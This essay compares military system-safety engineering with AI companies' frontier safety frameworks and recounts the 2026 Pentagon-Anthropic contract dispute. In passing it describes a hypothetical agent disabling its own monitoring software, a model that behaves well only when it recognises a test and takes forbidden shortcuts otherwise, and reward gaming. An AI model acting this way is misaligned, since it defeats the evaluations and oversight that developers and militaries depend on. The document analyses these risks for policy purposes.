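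Each company identifies dangerous capabilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up the improvement of AI. For each, a model reaches the "high" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "critical" threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

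The company then tests each new model. A model that reaches the high threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold also needs them during development. The test results aren't always clear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon of mass destruction.

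These frameworks address two dangers. The first is misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm, for example to plan a cyberattack. The second is misalignment, where the model pursues something its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent might disable the software that monitors it because the monitoring slows down its task.

Company leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, usually on the advice of an internal group. They don't need any customer to agree, whereas the military standard gives the future user a formal role in accepting the larger risks.

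The frameworks cover only part of what the companies do. The companies also publish usage policies, train models to refuse some requests and measure how often models get facts wrong. But reaching a threshold triggers the heaviest obligations, and an ordinary mistake falls far short of that.

### Safety, security, reliability and ethics

Both sides also use "safety" loosely for three related ideas. One is reliability, which means that a system consistently does what its specification requires. Targeting software that always follows its specification is reliable, but it is unsafe if the specification omits a check for hospitals. A truck that won't start is unreliable, but it is safe while it sits in the depot.

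Security is protection against someone who means harm, such as an enemy who inserts false examples into a model's training data. Poor security can make a system unsafe, but stopping an enemy who looks for gaps in a defence takes different measures from preventing an accidental fault such as a frayed wire. Much of what AI companies call safety, including nearly all their work on misuse, would count as security in a military programme.

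Ethics concerns whether anyone should build or use a system at all. People could still object to a surveillance system that worked exactly as designed, resisted every hacker and injured nobody, and better engineering would not resolve their objections.

The Pentagon also mixes these ideas. One of its five ethical principles for AI is that systems should be "reliable", and the principle calls for testing their "safety, security, and effectiveness" within defined uses. An engineer who is told that the Pentagon has approved a system under its ethical principles may therefore be hearing mostly about test results.

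### A clinic missing from a summary

Suppose an intelligence headquarters uses a frontier model to summarize dozens of reports about a building. One report mentions a clinic on the ground floor. The model leaves out the clinic, an analyst nominates the building as a target, and a strike kills patients.

A military safety engineer would begin with the whole system, which under the standard includes people, data and procedures as well as software. The hazard is that a summary can omit that a site is protected. The mishap is the strike, which counts as catastrophic because it could kill at least one person.

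The probability takes more work to estimate. Say the model drops such a fact from one summary in 10,000, and later checks catch 99 of every 100 omissions. One summary in a million then leads to a wrongful strike. That rate is low, but if the military produces 1,000 such summaries a day, it should expect one of these strikes about every 1,000 days. Over several years of use, that is at least "occasional", which makes the risk high, and only the service's top acquisition official could accept it.

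The engineer would then go down the list of remedies. The military could forbid the use of summaries in choosing targets, which would remove the hazard. It could have separate software check every proposed target against the no-strike list (the register of protected sites) and block any match. Telling analysts to read the original reports is the weakest remedy. Lewis leaned towards changes in procedure and training when he wrote about overtrust, but under the standard they should not be the only protection against this hazard.

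The company's engineers could run every test in their framework on the same model and find nothing, because summarising a report badly doesn't help anyone build a weapon and the model did not pursue a goal of its own. If they learned of the omission, they would probably record it as a quality problem. They can truthfully tell the Pentagon that the model is below every risk threshold, but an official used to the military matrix could easily take this to mean that somebody has rated the risk of a wrongful strike as low.

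*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes an Israeli algorithm that counted phones connected to nearby cell towers to estimate how many civilians a strike in Gaza might affect. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. Israeli forces also used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations for targeting, although such models were less accurate in Arabic.

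The case doesn't fit the military standard perfectly either. The standard defines a mishap as unintentional, but the aircrew meant to hit the building. The definition can stretch to cover the patients' deaths, which nobody intended, but the standard grew out of accident prevention. The 2023 amendment helped by adding a definition of civilian harm. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a Pentagon plan to protect civilians required the change, and its examples were weapon features, such as a way to abort after launch. Programmes must now look for civilian-harm requirements that apply to a system and pass them on to subcontractors, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. In principle, those requirements could extend to the supplier of a summarising model. But the plan dates from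 the previous administration, and it is unclear how much weight programmes give it now.

### A model that recognises a test

In the other case, a company puts a model in charge of a simulated computer network and gives it a tempting chance to break the rules. The model follows the rules, but writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. When the evaluators make the simulation more realistic, the model stops making such remarks and starts taking forbidden shortcuts.

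The company has good reason for alarm even though nothing has gone wrong outside the laboratory. Its framework depends on tests, so a model that behaves better when tested could stay below a threshold it should trigger. The result may also be a sign of misalignment, because a model that follows a rule only when it seems to be watched has not adopted the rule.

An engineer working from 882E would have trouble classifying this behaviour because it has no severity of its own. It might cost a few hundred dollars in a model that formats travel claims, but lead to deaths in one that manages ammunition supplies. The closest term in the standard is "causal factor", a mechanism that triggers a hazard. The engineer could list test recognition as a causal factor under every hazard the model might cause, but would then need a probability for each, and those figures normally come from trials, which the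 model has learned to recognise.

Engineers have seen something similar in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, and investigators were eventually able to find it. A model can learn this kind of behavior in training without anyone intending it, and the behavior is much harder to find by inspection.

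The military method can handle the problem if engineers treat it as a weakness in their evidence. They could assume a higher probability for each hazard than the trials suggest, and lower it only as records of real use come in. To do that they would have to know about the behaviour, and the company is most likely to have seen it. In the clinic case, the military would have to inform the company, which can't rate that risk unless the military explains what it does with the summaries.

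### A human in the loop

The two sides also misunderstand each other about human control. Engineers and journalists often use the phrase "human in the loop", which most people take to mean that a person approves each attack. Directive 3000.09 instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require such approval.

A commander might send a drone to search a stretch of desert for enemy radars and destroy any it finds. Nobody approves the individual strikes, so no human is in the loop. The drone may still satisfy the directive if the commander understood the area and the weapon, and the weapon passed its tests and reviews. A company that asked for a human in the loop and got a promise to follow the directive would get less than it asked for, and might not notice.

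Having a human in the loop can also guarantee too little. An analyst who approves targets from a model's list at a rate of one every 20 seconds is in the loop for every strike, but hardly has time to judge anything. A third phrase, "meaningful human control", deals with this better. Brookings (2024), the Washington think tank, defines it in three parts in a glossary published for talks with Chinese experts: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for effective control. The hurried analyst fails the second part and probably the first, while the commander with the radar-hunting drone might meet all three.

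The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft law of June 2026 calls for human power to supervise and stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", another phrase that will need interpreting, but these provisions would not require them to approve each shot.

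In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapon" means. Tan favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. That seems sensible for the drone, which the definitions were written for, but they don't cover the analyst's list, because a person selects every target.

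### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, think the difference in vocabulary does serious damage. They argue that AI companies have taken established terms from safety engineering and weakened their meanings while keeping the terms' authority. They call this "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with who decides how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis, held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and public values should determine how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. AI has no agreed limit of this kind, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue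 that the companies have set their own instead.

Their best example is the "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting. Engineers need a target before they start, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 uses, and they use the case to show whether the system meets it. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework instead described "a robustness target set based on a safety case", which reverses the order. Another company's version was a case that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or "cause large-scale catastrophe", but it gave no figure for how likely that could be and did not define catastrophe.

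An official who sees a familiar term may assume that the work it usually refers to has been done, and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". In their view, the Pentagon has contributed to this problem because Task Force Lima, its group on generative AI, chose to evaluate general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. They add that once people associate "safety" with speculation about future machines, politicians can dismiss it as hand-wringing, even though it is the same discipline that keeps power stations running.

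Much of this is right. The clinic case shows how a truthful statement about thresholds can mislead an official, and the AI Now Institute is surely correct that nobody can evaluate a military AI system without considering a specific use. Some details are out of date. The article quotes early versions of the frameworks, and OpenAI has since put numbers on severe harm. The article's doubts about the models' usefulness in war also now seem wrong, but its argument about terminology doesn't depend on them.

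The best reply is that the established method was not ready for these systems. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, told a defence engineering conference that 882E contained no guidance on AI. Green, a Navy civilian speaking for himself, quoted the cover letter of a draft successor from January 2021, which called the standard "woefully lacking" on the subject. Software safety analysis had assumed deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that by 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, not all of them about AI, and had not decided whether to revise it.

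So a company that used only the traditional terms could not have described a model that recognises tests well. Khlaaf and Myers West object that people have always misused technology. That is true, but it leaves out misalignment. They treat worries about what a model itself might do as too speculative to verify. A model that recognises tests is a counterexample, because evaluators can change how realistic a test looks and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

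The appeal to democracy is also weaker for the military than for nuclear power. Acceptable risk under 882E is whatever the authorised official will accept. Congress and the public do not set the levels in the matrix, and Starr himself thought that military organisations weigh risks more like autocracies. Pentagon officials do have some advantage over company executives because they answer to elected leaders. But replacing the companies' thresholds with the Pentagon's would still leave most of the decision with insiders.

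The two traditions can be combined. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that systematic safety thinking could improve capability evaluations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a hazard-analysis method developed for complex engineered systems to frontier models. Green, in turn, took examples from AI research, such as a cleaning robot that might learn to game its own reward. His reading list for military engineers included a 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. It would be reasonable for the military to define the use, rate the severity and accept the risk, while the company supplies evidence about how the model fails. Both sides would then use "safety case" only for an argument about a particular use.

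### A shared glossary

A glossary would show people where the same word has two meanings, though it would not improve either method. Five words cause particular trouble. The military senses of "capability" and "safety case" below follow Khlaaf and Myers West, and the military sense of "red team" follows DeLuca and Vega.

| Word | Usual military or engineering meaning | Usual meaning at AI companies |
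|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage | Low risk that a model enables severe misuse or acts against its developers' intentions |
| Catastrophic | At least one death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Harm on a mass scale, often thousands of deaths |
| Capability | The ability to carry out a specified course of action | Anything a model can do, including things nobody asked for |
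| Red team | An independent group that challenges a commander's plan, partly from the enemy's point of view | People who try to make a model misbehave or produce harmful output |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | An argument that a model will not cause large-scale harm, often across many uses |

The US-China glossaries are a useful model because each side wrote its own definitions without trying to agree on shared ones. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Each team found that it needed to know exactly what the other meant, so each published a glossary for the other to read. The American team took definitions from government documents where it could. Brookings published the American glossary in August 2024, then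 added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The glossary has no official standing, and any official policy overrides it.

The format lets people record a difference without settling it. It also lets them admit ignorance. For example, the American entry on "trustworthy AI" states that there is no way to measure how far users trust an AI system. The glossary covers the concerns of both officers and AI researchers. It includes ordinary military terms, such as target validation, as well as "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it is misaligned or deceptive.

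Definitions of "catastrophic" can differ widely, even between two documents that an American official could use in the same week. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. For the United States, 20% is nearly 70 million people. Under 882E, one death is enough for an event to count as catastrophic.

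Whether the glossary has prevented any misunderstanding is hard to know, and there is no public test of it. A military-industry version would have some advantages, since the two sides share a language and a legal system and are not preparing to fight each other. It would need a few things that the US-China version lacks:

- Worked cases. People can accept the same definition of human judgement and still disagree about the analyst with 20 seconds per target, and they will only find out by discussing the analyst.
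- A column for integrators such as Palantir.
- Dates and version numbers for every definition, with someone responsible for updating them, because the companies rewrite their frameworks far more often than the Pentagon rewrites its standards.

The working group on 882E would be a natural place to start the dialogue. It brings together safety specialists from the services, and its 2024 membership list includes the Pentagon's AI office but not the AI companies.

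### Why contracts are harder

The two sides could skip the discussion and write the definitions into contracts, which would bind them both. The Pentagon already does this with 882E. When a contract requires the standard, its definitions become mandatory, and a supplier has to treat one death as catastrophic unless the Pentagon formally approves different wording. The working group rejected the only private standard it considered a plausible replacement, partly because the text was not contractually binding.

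Binding definitions take a long time to agree on. The civilian-harm amendment had the defense secretary's backing and a fixed deadline, but by Hales's account it still took 13 months from the approval of the plan and was finished only three days before the deadline. The fuller revision that Green described had been in draft since January 2021, and 882E was still in force in 2026.

This is slow because contract wording has practical consequences. In a discussion, a company can write down what the Pentagon means by "appropriate levels of human judgment" without conceding anything. In a contract, the same words determine whether the military may use a model for a particular mission and whether the company may object, so each side has to consider how a future official, executive or judge might read them. Vagueness also benefits whoever will interpret the phrase later. The directive's wording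 has lasted since 2012, perhaps because it leaves commanders room for weapons that nobody had yet designed, and a company that wants a firm limit is asking the Pentagon to give up some of that room. The 2026 fight over contract wording was partly about this.

Negotiators could use a glossary to find the terms they read differently before they sign, though it could not settle such a dispute. Most entries could stay non-binding. The few that affect a right or a duty could go into the contract with worked cases, because two parties who can't agree on a definition of human control may well agree that the analyst with 20 seconds does not have it.

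## The 2026 dispute over use limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the phrase "all lawful uses" in a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic insisted on keeping two use limits, which it called red lines. These excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model picks targets and attacks them without a person's decision.

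The dispute is a useful but imperfect test of what dialogue can settle. Senior people on both sides talked for three months before the government punished the company, but they were negotiating a contract, and the talks ended with a deadline. The best public account of the talks is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on the two sides' emails.

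### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded the two red-line uses. The Pentagon did not treat those exclusions as a danger at the time, and its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

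In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop its use limits and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two. Between 4 December and 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. On 15 January Amodei explained the company's reasons in detail, writing that the limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

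Two events that month made agreement harder. On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's news article on the later appeal, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could make an exception for Anthropic only by departing from a department-wide rule.

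Both sides also argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies in an essay published in January. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In February Michael told investors that Anthropic was the only holdout among the four AI companies with Pentagon contracts, according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*.

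Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats are contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

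Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

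The paperwork for the designation came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify it, and on 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal finding. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Emails between the two men became public at the end of June. From these, Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic* that the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses these models, and only secondarily about access to Claude.

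### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The 2010 law defines it as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product so as to, among other things, deny or disrupt its function.

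Lin heard the case under the older law. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In her view, the law targets covert attacks, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying from Anthropic.

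The 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

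In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Because Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude, even a well-meaning Anthropic could deny the Pentagon a function the Pentagon needs. The majority found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. It also found that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic received the reasons on 19 March and replied, but did not change Hegseth's mind.

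Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as covering only deceptive and subversive acts like these. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described narrower threats.

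The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, according to Bot Mutiny. The courts differ mainly over why the Pentagon acted, and there is some evidence for each view. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was designated only after it refused the term, which supports the majority. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Probably both the refusal and the criticism mattered. The motive is important for dialogue because a company can avoid punishment over a contract term by signing, whereas punishment for criticism would make any public disagreement risky.

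On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

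The rest of the government has been friendlier. In April, Anthropic and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic." Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

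### The case for all lawful uses

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, and voters can remove the president who commands it, but they didn't elect Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. AFPI's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

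Use limits also raise practical problems. The Pentagon buys from several AI companies, and if each had its own limits, planners would need to know which model they could use for which task. The limits would also need interpreting, because "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and a company that wrote the term would expect a say in what it means. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

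The other half of the argument is that a model could stop working at a bad moment. Michael gave the investors the hypothetical example of an agent the military relies on suddenly stopping because of a safeguard its maker built in. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

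This fear has some basis in how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains the model to follow a constitution, a written set of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The D.C. Circuit found that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon could keep an old version that it has tested, but it would fall behind without new ones, and Anthropic trains all of them. A company that strongly opposes a use might therefore train its next model to refuse it, even if the contract allows that use.

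### The case for the red lines

Anthropic argues that surveillance law was written for a world without capable AI. For example, an agency might buy location records collected by phone apps. One record reveals very little, and the agency doesn't have the staff to read billions of them, but a model could combine them to show where each person sleeps and which protests they attend. The purchases and the analysis might all be legal, in which case a promise to follow the law would permit much of what most people mean by mass surveillance. Amodei also warned Michael of accidents, in which Claude collected more information about Americans than its user intended. Congress could close the gap, and some bills would set use limits by law, but a company selling a model has to decide what to do in the meantime.

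Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The model would have to classify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch the weapon. Manufacturers ordinarily warn customers about the limits of their products, as when an aircraft maker states how much weight a plane can carry. But they do not normally reserve the right to end the contract if a commander decides to exceed the limit in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted its limit to be binding.

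The company's weapons argument is also temporary, because a limit based on reliability should end once a model is reliable. Its objection to mass surveillance, however, is largely political and moral, since more accurate models would make such surveillance easier. Anthropic confirmed this when it told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei's appeal to failure modes was sincere as far as the emails show, but it explained only part of the company's position.

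### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published the main use clauses of its agreement in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. It lists three red lines. Two are close to Anthropic's, and the third excludes high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores for citizens. The contract is narrower than the list. ("US persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents.)

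| Subject | Key wording | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | Unlawful uses | Any lawful use that no other clause excludes |
| Autonomous weapons | Not to "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Replacing a person whom the rules already require | Autonomous weapons for which no rule requires human control |
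| Other high-stakes decisions | Not to assume those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Making a decision that the rules reserve for a person | Advising that person, or making decisions the rules do not reserve |
| Weapons testing | "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" under Directive 3000.09 | Fielding a weapon without the tests | Fielding it after the tests |
| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons | Monitoring outside the listed laws and orders | Monitoring within them |
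| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Police work that those laws forbid to the military | Support that they allow |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons | Deliberate surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies | Collection that nobody intended |

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. It applies only where a law or policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. If no other rule requires human control of a drone that hunts enemy radars, the clause does not stop a model from directing it.

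OpenAI relies more on where its model runs. It supplies the model only from cloud data centres and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after it loses contact with its base, but less clear for one with a working radio link, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the order.

OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could soon matter, since the president ordered a new version of the directive in June. OpenAI's announcement quotes only part of the contract, and the rest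 may settle whether later changes apply.

The surveillance wording of 2 March is much stronger. It covers bought data, the gap that Anthropic's argument exposed. Because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", a Pentagon lawyer might argue that it merely restates the law. But that argument would be hard to defend, because the next sentence records that the Pentagon understands the clause to prohibit deliberate monitoring with commercial data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Accidental collection, the other danger Amodei had raised, remains unresolved.

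Three days after Hegseth punished Anthropic for insisting on use limits, his department accepted one from OpenAI that seems to go beyond existing law. It may have been easier to accept because OpenAI had first agreed to all lawful purposes, and the new wording presented the limit as the Pentagon's existing view. OpenAI reported that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

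The agreement is also hard to reconcile with Michael's fear of a model that stops working. OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model, and has security-cleared engineers involved. By its own account, it can therefore see and block some uses while the system runs. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. If sudden stoppages were the Pentagon's main concern, it should have worried more about OpenAI's arrangement than Anthropic's.

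Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's limits cover an analyst who approves a target from a model's list every 20 seconds. Because a person makes each decision, the warfare is not autonomous in Anthropic's sense, and the analyst has given the approval that OpenAI's contract protects. The dispute was about uses of Claude that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be making, and it did little to limit the use of models to rank targets.

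### Mistaken facts

The clearest factual error concerned remote access. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and on 17 March he told the court that the company was reasonably likely to do so. But Anthropic hands over a finished model, and once it is running on military systems the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In another statement a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were calling real-time access "not DoW's true concern".

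An engineer could have explained this to Michael in an afternoon. He both negotiated the contract and assessed the risk, although Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to a different under secretary, the one for intelligence. Lin treated that as a breach of procedure. It was also a missed opportunity, because someone outside the dispute might have asked how the model was installed.

Some of the evidence that Claude refuses government work came from its commercial version, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version would not answer some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A military user could reasonably worry about these refusals, but they are weak evidence of how the military version behaves.

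The question about the Maduro operation did more damage. The district court could establish only that an Anthropic executive said something to a software vendor about the use of Claude. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong, or had some other concern. Michael took the remark as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation. The remark had reached the Pentagon through a contractor, and a direct channel between the company and the military users might have prevented the suspicion.

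Correcting these errors did not end the dispute. After the claim about remote access failed, the government defended the same designation by arguing that Anthropic could tamper with future versions, and it won in the appeals court on similar reasoning. A charitable reading is that the facts came too late, though one could also conclude that they never mattered. By the time the engineers gave their evidence, the president had announced the punishment and Hegseth had called it final, and officials find it much easier to drop a mistaken belief before they have acted on it in public.

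### Questions that tests could narrow

The two sides could test how reliably Claude identifies targets. They could build a set of realistic cases, including damaged vehicles and civilians close to soldiers, measure how often the model gets them wrong, and compare the results with those of trained people. Anthropic might learn that the model does better than the company feared in some narrow setting, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and the Pentagon might find error rates that no official would want to accept. The directive already requires tests of this kind for autonomous weapons, so the two sides were closer on this issue than Hegseth implied in his posts.

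Testers could also measure refusals by giving Claude Gov several thousand ordinary military tasks and counting how many it declines. This would give the Pentagon a figure to compare across suppliers, in place of Michael's hypothetical agent and the health agency's experience.

The danger that a company will hide something in a new version is harder to test for. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already examine each new Claude model before anyone uses it for operations, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Lin noted that the government had not explained why this was inadequate. One possible explanation is that models sometimes recognise tests and behave better during them, so no set of trials can fully rule out a hidden tendency. But every frontier model has this weakness, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" systems. At the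 hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Better tests can reduce the unpredictability, but they can do less about distrust of a particular company.

### Who decides

Michael's memo accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced the accusation to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Lin found no other evidence for the accusation. Anthropic apparently saw the offer as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that a commander would have to call a company for permission.

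Michael had noticed a real problem, despite some misunderstanding. Suppose missiles are approaching a base and only an automated system can respond quickly enough. If a contract forbids using the model to direct the defences, and only the company can lift the ban, the company does have a role in the operation. The two sides could have written exceptions for such cases in advance, as the Pentagon's own directive does by exempting certain supervised defensive systems from senior review. That would have removed the need for the telephone call, though somebody would still have had to decide which exceptions to allow.

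Tests and briefings cannot settle that last question. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but held that Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for a few uses. Hegseth regarded the refusal as an attempt to seize a veto. By then each could describe the other's position fairly accurately, so they still disagreed even though they had reached mutual understanding on this point in the sense that matters to Lewis's plan.

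The two sides also disagreed about whether "lawful" was a sufficient limit on surveillance. The Pentagon thought existing law already forbade the abuses Anthropic feared, while Anthropic thought the law had gaps. Lawyers could have listed the gaps, and the wording in OpenAI's contract suggests the Pentagon would have agreed to close at least one. But a company that distrusts future governments and a department that rejects outside limits on principle will still want different contracts.

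A deal may still have been possible. Michael thought on 4 March that the two sides were very close, and negotiators often find wording that both sides can sign without agreeing on the underlying principle. The public quarrel made this harder. Amodei had committed himself in essays and interviews, and Hegseth could hardly accept limits from a company he had just accused of "arrogance and betrayal". A leaked internal memo, in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", cannot have helped.

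### The freedom to walk away

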